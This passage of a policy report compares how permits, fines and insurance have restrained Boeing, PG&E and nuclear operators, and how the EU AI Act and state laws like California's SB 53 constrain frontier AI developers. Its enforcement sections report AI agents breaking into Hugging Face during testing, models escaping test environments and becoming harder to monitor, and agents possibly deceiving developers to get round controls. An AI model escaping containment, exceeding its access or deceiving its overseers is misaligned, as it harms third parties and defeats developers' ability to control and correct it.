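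Reports differ on whether a formal limit on Boeing's production still exists. AirInsight (2026), an aviation trade site, wrote in September that the FAA had lifted the limit in March 2026 and now judged Boeing by its performance, and that Boeing's next target was 53 planes a month. If the FAA did lift the limit in March, it still reviewed the factory before a production increase two months later. The FAA also used more of its own staff to approve new designs. When it approved a smaller version, the MAX-7, in August after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and safety assessments.

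No study has measured whether the limit made Boeing's planes safer. Boeing also replaced its chief executive in 2024 and faced investigators, prosecutors and angry airlines, any of whom could have forced improvements. But the limit clearly made Boeing's growth depend on satisfying inspectors. If Boeing receives an illustrative $50 million for each MAX, a one-month delay in going from 42 planes a month to 47 holds back $250 million, slightly more than its criminal fine of 2021. Most of that revenue is postponed rather than lost, since airlines would take years to get replacements from Airbus. But the amount held back grows with each month of delay, whereas Boeing had to pay the fine only once.

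### PG&E after its conviction

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) delivers power to about 16 million people in northern and central California, who have no other network to switch to. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. The state's utilities commission imposed $1.6 billion in penalties in 2015. A jury convicted PG&E of federal crimes the next year, and the court fined it a further $3 million, the legal maximum. PG&E then spent five years on probation under a federal judge, William Alsup, and a court-appointed monitor inspected its work (NBC Bay Area, 2022).

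In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E’s Probation* (2022), Alsup called PG&E's conduct "a crime spree" and acknowledged that his attempt to reform the company had failed. He reported that during its five years of probation PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires, which burned nearly 1.5 million acres and killed 113 people. KQED put the deaths at 111. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a single 2018 fire.

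The first crimes concerned gas pipelines and the later ones power lines, so the case may show only that punishing one part of PG&E did little to change another. Alsup accepted that drought and heat also made the fires worse. But he said these were reasons to take more care, and that PG&E had for decades neglected its legal duty to clear trees near its lines. He thought it was still at least seven years from catching up when probation ended. PG&E had left most of the tree work to outside contractors, then blamed them in court when a tree they had missed started a fire.

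Switching off power lines before windstorms did work for a while. After fires in 2017, Alsup proposed making PG&E do this wherever dangerous trees still stood near its lines. PG&E fought the proposal, partly because its customers needed electricity, and he reluctantly dropped it. The company later adopted a similar programme voluntarily. In 2019, despite severe windstorms, none of its local distribution lines started a fire, although one of its long-distance lines did. Photographs after the storms showed hundreds of trees and branches lying across lines that PG&E had switched off.

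Many customers complained about the power cuts, and PG&E relaxed the rules for deciding which lines to switch off. This suited the customers but endangered people living near the lines. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started a fire that killed four people. Because the shutoff programme was voluntary, PG&E could weaken it without the court's permission. Judge Alsup would have had more control if he had made it a condition of probation.

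The case also shows that courts have few effective threats against a company that provides an essential service. A judge could not close PG&E without cutting off millions of people. Larger damages could not fully deter it either, since wildfire claims had already driven it into bankruptcy in 2019, and most survivors were still waiting for compensation in 2022. Federal prosecutors did not ask to extend the probation because they might not have been legally able to extend it beyond five years. Six days after it ended, California gave the company a safety certificate. University of San Diego's *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (2022) explains that PG&E had met the statutory requirements for the certificate, which did not mean that it had done everything possible to prevent fires. Judge Alsup was still calling PG&E a continuing menace, and by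 then he thought California should split it into at least two companies.

### Why permission works better than fines

A regulator that relies on fines has to discover the violation and prove it, often against a company with better lawyers. A firm that needs permission has to show the regulator that it is ready. Boeing could not raise production by hiding its factory problems, because the FAA inspected the lines before agreeing. Fines deter less when a firm may escape scrutiny, and requiring permission makes escape much less likely, though still possible, as the original approval of the MAX shows.

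A regulator can more easily refuse a firm permission for something new when the firm can carry on with its existing business. Closing Boeing, Wells Fargo or PG&E would have done enormous harm, and each company knew it. But the FAA could hold Boeing at 38 planes a month, and the Fed could stop Wells Fargo from growing, while both firms continued to serve their customers. Both wanted to grow, so they had a reason to cooperate. This kind of pressure is much weaker against a utility like PG&E, which already supplies nearly everyone in its territory. A frontier AI developer is more like Boeing. A regulator with the legal power could delay its next model while customers kept using the current one. The delay would be harder to maintain if it gave a foreign rival the lead.

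Inspectors on the premises help only if they are independent and somebody acts on what they find. The Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA understood the aircraft, but they depended on Boeing for their careers. PG&E's monitor was independent and reported many faults, but the judge who read the reports had few usable penalties. American nuclear power plants have permanent on-site inspectors from a regulator that can order a reactor to shut down, and insurers and rival operators also review the plants.

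The fines in these cases achieved less. PG&E's $1.6 billion penalty did not lead it to clear the trees near its power lines, and Boeing's criminal settlement did not prevent the door plug failure three years later. Both companies might have behaved worse without the fines, so neither case shows that fines have no effect. Smaller fines may also work on firms that the authorities could close without serious disruption.

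The causal evidence is strongest for small firms, which are the least relevant to frontier AI developers. Researchers can compare hundreds of small workplaces with and without an inspection, but they have no such comparison group for Boeing. The bank study falls in between, since it covers large firms but relies on matching. For the most powerful companies there are only case histories, which are a biased sample because official inquiries usually follow disasters rather than accidents that a regulator prevented. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, although the FAA delegated much of its work throughout that period. Better engines, training and accident reporting also contributed to that record, and nobody has worked out how much the regulator contributed.

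## Do today's regulators restrain frontier AI developers?

A developer in the United States or the European Union can release a frontier model without a regulator's approval, whereas Boeing needs the FAA's approval for a new aircraft. The laws in force in late 2026 mostly require developers to publish safety plans, assess risks and report accidents. Officials can fine a developer that breaks these rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also restrict the sale of a model in Europe.

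### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers.

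*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The Commission can also impose fines for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but three states have, and their laws are close copies of each other. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and put most duties on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They aim to reduce catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of California's act, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills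 or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon such as a bioweapon, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

| Law | Which models and developers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, answer the Commission's questions | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
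| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | In force from January 2027 |
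| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York's | In force from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The safety framework is the developer's own plan for managing catastrophic risk. The states list the subjects it must cover, such as the abilities that would make a model dangerous, but let the developer choose the thresholds and precautions.

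Illinois is the first state to require an outside auditor to check whether developers follow their plans. The law firm guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by Morrison Foerster, explains that the auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and that the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

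New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement. The version of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts in the statement, so a developer with a dangerous model can file one as easily as a developer with a safe model. In Illinois, operating without a statement can cost $1,000 a day, an amount Anthropic earned about every half second in the third quarter of 2026.

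California's reporting duty is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California Legislature's list of amendments includes limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. The break-in apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. In that case, OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even such deception might not count if the test was designed to provoke it.

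### How large are the penalties?

The maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. It can be much less for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because the Commission must use turnover from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, which is less than its average daily revenue of about $184 million in the third quarter of 2026. Even if its fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, raising the maximum fine in 2027 to about $1.5 billion.

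The state penalties are tiny by comparison. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter, and $3 million about every 23 minutes. A developer with annual revenue of just over $500 million earns $1 million in about 18 hours. It would notice a penalty of that size, but a serious delay would cost it much more.

In the earlier example, a developer in a close race gained $210 million by skipping an extra month of testing. That total assumed $200 million of profit, which looks reasonable given Anthropic's recent growth. Its annual revenue run rate rose by $10 billion in October 2026, which adds about $830 million of revenue a month. If a new model accounted for a quarter of such a rise, delaying it by a month would postpone about $200 million of revenue, only part of which would be profit.

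A $3 million fine would not persuade this developer to spend $10 million on tests, even if it were certain to be caught and there were no race. A prosecutor could seek more by proving several violations, but ten first-offence penalties of $1 million each would only equal the cost of the tests. The states also punish failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework, so skipping the extra month of testing might not be a violation if the developer never promised it.

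The EU's penalties are large enough to matter. A fine of $1.5 billion would deter the developer if it saw more than a 14 percent chance of having to pay. The 2026 ceiling of $138 million would be too low to deter it in a close race, but would be enough outside a close race if it saw more than a 7 percent chance of having to pay. These are maximum fines, and the Commission must keep any fine proportionate to the offence. The EU sets higher ceilings for some other offences, such as €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for breaking the ban on AI systems that make fake intimate images (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

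Restricting a model's sale could cost a developer as much as a fine. The exact share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from the EU isn't known outside the company, but if it is a fifth, a month without European sales would cost about $1.4 billion at a run rate of $81 billion. A halt would also disrupt every European business that relies on Claude, so the Commission would be reluctant to order one. Blocking only a new model would be a more believable threat, because customers could keep using the old ones. The FAA's limit on Boeing's production likewise held back only new planes.

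### What have officials done so far?

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates them to the 24th in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Mätzler writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for some other AI systems, a company may leave a simple request unanswered. A developer of general-purpose models takes a greater risk by not answering, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine it for failing to comply with a request.

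The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they used outside experts to test those models and how they monitored them after release. It sent a separate set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. It also asked how the two developers had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. She said that the Commission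 still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The law may not fully cover such incidents. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers a model under test. The Commission could reply that duties to assess risks and secure a model make little sense if they start only at release, and a court might have to decide.

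In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Virkkunen said that an investigation was possible and that requests for information always come first. Developers deciding in 2026 whether to delay a model had not yet seen the Commission punish anyone for a safety failure. However, four months is a short time for a new regulator, especially one that must hear the developer before imposing a fine.

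American officials are conducting a wider range of inquiries but have less specific powers. Virkkunen noted that several states were investigating the developers. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was examining the industry. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, for example about a product's safety, but it does not license AI models.

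The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Nobody can enforce it in court. A company that breaks it may be embarrassed, and the president could retaliate in other ways, but neither threat depends on the accord. The accord may still be useful if the auditors find problems the companies would have missed.

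### Have the rules changed what developers do?

The Act's most plausible effect so far is on incident reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents to the AI Office, and without the Act they would have had no obligation to tell it anything. But Hugging Face, the victims and journalists also had reasons to publicise these cases, so the Commission might have heard about many of them anyway. Gaps in what the Commission received suggest the duty has not made reporting complete.

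The 30 companies without training-data summaries suggest that developers may neglect rules that nobody enforces. The EU's duty to publish these summaries began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. Some of the companies may have had a valid reason not to publish, since models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. But the companies also stayed out of the informal talks, and Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. Their answers to the formal requests will be an early test of whether the threat of a fine changes their behavior.

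Safety frameworks are harder to credit to SB 53 because developers were publishing them before it became law. Twelve companies had published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and California's legislators acknowledged in the bill that the major developers were already doing so voluntarily. The law may keep those developers from withdrawing their frameworks and lead other companies to write their first, but comparing the leading developers before and after the law would not reveal either effect.

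*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and the AI company Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so most of the companies could have promised much more by adopting what others had already promised.

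The scores were especially low on questions that would matter to a regulator. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, partly because many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development. Several judged risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Stelling and colleagues, who did the study at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, also found that some companies had weakened their promises over time without clearly justifying the change.

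These scores measure documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The scoring also required some subjective judgment. The study is most useful as a baseline, because repeating it in 2027 or 2028 would show whether frameworks became more specific once the state laws applied. SB 53 addresses one complaint by requiring large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks. But the justification does not have to be good, and developers can still weaken their frameworks.

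Regulation seems to have affected release dates the least. None of the four laws sets a waiting period, and in California a developer can publish the required report on a new model on the day it releases the model. Developers paused some of their work in 2026 after incidents in their own systems, but no regulator had ordered them to.

### Could disclosure make later lawsuits work?

The small state fines may matter less than the evidence these laws produce. When a victim sues for negligence, a published framework gives the court a starting point for judging proper care. If the developer skipped a month of testing that its framework promised, the victim can use the framework as evidence against it. California requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full information for five years. Illinois requires a developer to keep the unredacted audit for as long as it offers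 the model and five years afterward.

Victims can sue under ordinary negligence law, but neither New York's law nor Illinois's lets them sue for a breach of the law itself. The duties in New York's act add to those under other laws. Developers' confidential reports to the states are exempt from public-records requests, but that exemption alone does not prevent a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy.

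The effect could be much larger than that of a fine. In the testing example without a race, skipping the $10 million tests causes expected harm of $50 million. If victims had a 10 percent chance of winning in court, the developer would expect to pay $5 million, so it would skip the tests. If the framework raised their chance to 50 percent, the developer would expect to pay $25 million, and the tests would be worth doing. This assumes the developer could pay in full. In a close race, $25 million would still not outweigh the $210 million gain.

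Developers write the frameworks that victims would use against them in court. A company that promises a month of testing is easier to catch in a violation, and gives victims more useful evidence for a lawsuit, than one that promises to test "as appropriate". Fining companies for breaking their own promises could therefore encourage them to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that the wording was already vague in 2025, and they note that it is legally unclear what would violate a framework under SB 53.

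Audits solve only part of this problem, because an Illinois auditor can find that a developer ignored its framework but has little to check if the framework is vague. Minimum standards would address vagueness more directly. A New York bill, LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), would have the state's new AI office set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. LegiList shows no progress since the bill went to committee in May 2026.

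### Can the regulators check what developers tell them?

California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and those in Illinois go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These offices know how to respond to disasters, but judging whether a laboratory has tested a new model properly takes different skills. New York is creating an office inside its financial regulator and will charge large developers for its costs, so the office's funding will not depend on the legislature's yearly budget. Developers cannot withhold the money if they dislike the office's work, because they must pay their share to operate in the state.

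The AI Office has stronger powers and more technical help, including a lead scientific adviser for testing models. In an open letter, three civil society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the office still depends too much on what developers declare about themselves, and asked that the EU be able to verify claims about computing and test results. Uuk describes the letter in a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, but Virkkunen's remarks support the signatories on this point. The Commission was learning about serious incidents from newspapers, and the developers could not always tell it what had happened.

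Much of the problem is access. Even a regulator with excellent engineers cannot inspect a test it does not know about. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a model to evaluate it, which could reveal far more than another questionnaire.

### How the bills became weaker

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further than SB 53, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits and allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's limit of $1 million. SB 53's limit was originally $10 million, but legislators reduced it.

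New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the changes cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's.

Developers' lobbying probably contributed, but it is unclear how much. In Illinois, legislators changed a bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5. The changes clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. Some of these changes may have improved the bill, and the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans also had concerns.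 Legislators also postponed the bill's start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits.

The Illinois law still ended up stricter than the other two. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a record of the bill's progress, shows that it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. So AI regulation could win a large majority, at least for a law with small fines.

### Rival states and rival countries

New York's amendments lowered its penalties towards California's, which fits the fear that states will compete to be lenient. But Illinois then took a stricter approach by adding audits. A developer also gains little by moving its offices, because New York's act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Leaving would help only a developer willing to give up its New York customers.

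Congress is a bigger threat to the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. All three states also let developers satisfy some requirements by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois accepts federal rules as a substitute only if they include independent audits, but Congress could override that condition too. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys that the Financial Times cited in an article summarised by Uuk. That makes a stricter federal law more plausible, though President Trump could veto it.

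Developers can also argue that strict rules would let China take the lead. This is a serious objection to a rule that makes only American companies wait before training a model, because a Chinese rival could catch up in the meantime. It is weaker against rules about what a company may sell. The AI Act applies to Alibaba's models in Europe as well as OpenAI's, so a required test before sale there would delay both. A Chinese developer could still gain an advantage in markets without such a rule, and the Commission would find it harder to inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou than to question one that relies on European customers.

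The Commission is seeking agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, partly because incidents like the Hugging Face break-in cross borders. It has warned that fierce competition is pushing developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing. So by its own account, the powers it has had since August have not yet removed the incentive to skip tests.

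## What have insurers done for safety in other hazardous industries?

An insurer takes over part of a firm's losses, which gives the firm less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer also has its own reason to prevent accidents, and because it handles claims from many firms, it may understand the causes better than any one of them. Insurance makes an industry safer only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard adds.

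### How an insurer can make a firm more careful

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident costing $100 million, and the courts would make its owner pay all of it. Better valves would cost $300,000 a year and halve that chance, saving an average of $500,000 a year in accident costs. An uninsured owner with enough money would buy the valves, but an owner with full cover at a fixed premium would not, because the insurer would get the whole saving.

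The insurer can restore the incentive by inspecting the plant and cutting the premium by up to $500,000 if the owner fits the valves. It can also make the owner pay the first part of any loss, called a deductible, but here the deductible would have to exceed $60 million before the valves were worth buying. A stricter insurer can make the valves a condition of cover or refuse to insure the plant.

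In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff list other tools insurers use, including safety research, advice and dealings with public regulators. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Most of these tools work only if the insurer can see what the policyholder is doing. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than other drivers, and became 30 percent safer once monitored. He also cites a study that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, so insurance can both improve and reduce safety in the same industry.

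### Private regulation or damage control?

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments. They reasoned that a regulator has to learn how firms behave and which precautions work, and that insurers have more reason to learn this because they lose money when they judge a risk badly. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they noted that government regulators are not paid for performance. In housing, one of their examples, most buyers cannot tell whether a house would withstand a storm, but property insurers rate local building codes and press towns to enforce better ones.

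Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also American law professors, replied in 2022 that this overstates what insurance does. In the chemical plant example, the discount persuades the owner to buy valves that it would have bought if it had no insurance. The discount only restores the incentive that the insurer's own cover had removed. They also argued, as Trout explains, that a deductible is simply the uninsured part of the loss, and that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to make a plant safer, a rival can offer the safer plant a lower premium and take the customer.

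But suppose the plant's owner has only $40 million. It is judgment-proof, so the valves would save it only $200,000 a year on average, which is less than they cost, and it does not buy them. An insurer responsible for the full $100 million would save $500,000 a year from the valves and could insist on them. The owner would then take more care with insurance than without it, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. But the owner would not choose this policy. Even if the premium only covered expected claims, the policy and the valves would cost $800,000 a year, while going uninsured would cost it an expected $400,000, so the government would have to make insurance compulsory.

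Evidence from pollution insurance roughly fits this reasoning. According to Trout, studies of small, frequent pollution found that insurance sometimes increased harm and at best reduced it slightly, while studies of large oil spills and leaking storage tanks found that it reduced harm. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems and proposes a mutual insurer for AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, although he reports the failures as well as the successes.

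### Who pays for an American nuclear accident?

Nuclear power is the most promising example of insurers acting as regulators. In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers were reluctant to provide it. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance and limited what they had to pay the public after an accident.

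Compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States now comes in layers. The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes these layers with figures for 2025.

1. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies, pays the first $500 million of harm to the public. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year.

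2. If the harm is greater, the operators share the excess equally, up to about $158 million for each reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that provides about $15 billion.

3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, operators can owe up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. That brings the total to a little over $16 billion.

4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

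If a nuclear accident cost the public $5 billion, American Nuclear Insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. The operator that caused the accident would pay the same amount per reactor as every other operator, which creates moral hazard. The economist Anthony Heyes concluded that the Price-Anderson Act had largely relieved individual operators of liability for damage beyond the plant.

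The sharing also gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, since it could owe $158 million per reactor for another operator's mistake. But that reason was not enough by itself. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, and Trout points out that the operators did not set up an effective way to police each other until after a serious accident in 1979. The shared layer was easy to ignore because they owed nothing to it until an accident happened.

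In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The insurers did well at compensating people. They were ready to help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they advanced those people money for living expenses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC. But the plant's liability insurance had not prevented the accident.

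### The operators begin to watch each other

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). INPO inspects plants, grades them and tells their operators what to improve. By 2011, it was inspecting 104 reactors belonging to 26 companies every two years (Oil & Gas Journal, *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*).

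Joseph Rees called his history of this change *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators had realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO relied mostly on embarrassment. It told the heads of these companies how their plants compared, and few wanted their peers to see them as the industry's weak point.

Insurance also gave INPO leverage over nuclear operators. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required operators to insure their own sites because it feared that a company might be unable to pay to clean up a damaged reactor. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells this cover. NEIL is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and it sells policies only to members of INPO. An operator that left INPO would therefore probably have trouble meeting the terms of its licence.

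INPO's inspections also affect what NEIL charges, according to Trout. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*, NEIL has its own loss-prevention department, staffed by nuclear engineers who work with the operators. ANI also inspects plants, and can add a surcharge to a plant's premium if the plant scores badly on ANI's Engineering Rating Factor. ANI's scores tend to agree with the NRC's reports and INPO's grades, which suggests that the inspectors are measuring something real, though they may also influence each other.

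Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) insures operators' own reactors, while American Nuclear Insurers covers the public's claims against the operators. NEIL still has a reason to prevent a meltdown that would harm the neighbours, but only because the same meltdown would destroy an expensive plant. An insurer that covered only a company's property would gain nothing from preventing an accident that hurt outsiders but left the property intact.

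A shared reputation can also lead companies to hide information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to expose bad practices at both companies. They settled abruptly, under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more publicity. INPO does not normally publish its safety scores, so people living near a plant cannot use them.

### Peach Bottom

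The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by Philadelphia Electric, shows how much INPO could do alone. INPO inspected it in late 1985 and found 431 shortcomings, 141 of them in how staff did their work. According to a chronology of the plant by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote to the chairman of Philadelphia Electric that standards there were "unacceptably low". In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of errors by operators, and a senior official wrote to the chairman about their complacency.

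Neither warning worked. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down both of its working reactors after finding that control room staff had been sleeping on the job. At least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed managers, at the plant and at head office, for failing to find and correct the problem.

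Philadelphia Electric's first plan to reopen the plant understated the company's problems. In January 1988 Pate sent the company another letter, this time attacking its management and its revised plan for reorganising. When the company passed the letter to the NRC on 29 January, its president, Austin (1988), wrote in the covering note that the letter raised no new issues of substance. He resigned five days later. In April the company produced a much fuller plan, with new managers, after what the NRC called "considerable prodding" from the NRC and other outside organisations.

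Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. He does not name the owner, but it was probably Philadelphia Electric. If so, "leaking" may be misleading, because the company itself sent at least this letter to the NRC.

In early 1986 INPO's Pate told Philadelphia Electric that its standards were too low, and little changed. Two years later he made a similar complaint, and the company's president was gone within a month. The main difference was that by then the NRC had closed the plant and would decide when it could reopen. The NRC voted to allow this in 1989, by which time the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million.

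Insurance probably contributed little to that outcome. If ANI had raised the premium for an average site by half, at 2025 prices, the company would have paid an extra $750,000 a year. NEIL charges separately for property cover, so the full cost of a bad inspection could be higher, but it would still be far below $250 million. The NRC's fines were also small. It proposed fining the company $1.25 million, then the largest fine in the agency's history, and each of 33 operators between $500 and $1,000.

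### How much of the improvement is due to insurance?

Trout regards American nuclear power since Three Mile Island as an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself. But INPO, NEIL and stricter government rules all arrived within a few years of each other, after the accident had frightened the whole industry. These changes affected every operator, so there is no uninsured group for comparison. Gudgel (2022), in *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety*, studied nuclear power, pollution and hospital cybersecurity and concluded that insurance can make firms safer. His case studies show that this is possible, but they do not show how much of the nuclear improvement came from insurance.

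Insurers seem to have judged the danger of nuclear accidents well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government's latest estimate was once every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. By 1981 they had the advantage of having seen the Three Mile Island accident, which happened after the government made its estimate. Even so, insurers had less reason to believe a reassuring forecast because their own money was at stake.

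The evidence shows, at most, that insurance strengthened a safety system that worked mainly for other reasons. Insurance made it hard for operators to leave INPO and gave INPO's grades financial consequences. Operators had carried ANI's liability cover for two decades before INPO existed, and that cover alone did not prevent the 1979 accident that led to INPO's creation.

### Two kinds of insurance that did less

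Cyber insurance pays a company's costs after hackers break in. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff examined it in 2025 as a warning for AI, and found that insurers sometimes hire lawyers who hide damaging information about the attack. This can save the insurer money by reducing what the client may have to pay in court, but it also prevents other companies from learning how the hackers got in, which can increase the risk of harm.

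Trout is more positive about cyber insurers because they have priced the risk fairly well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the American industry's claims that year came to only 32 percent of its premiums. When claims jumped in 2020 and 2021, insurers quickly raised their prices. But good pricing shows only that insurers can protect themselves. Most of their policies have low limits or exclude the worst attacks, and an insurer that can change its price every year has less need to make its clients more secure. A few large insurers do invest in prevention for their biggest clients.

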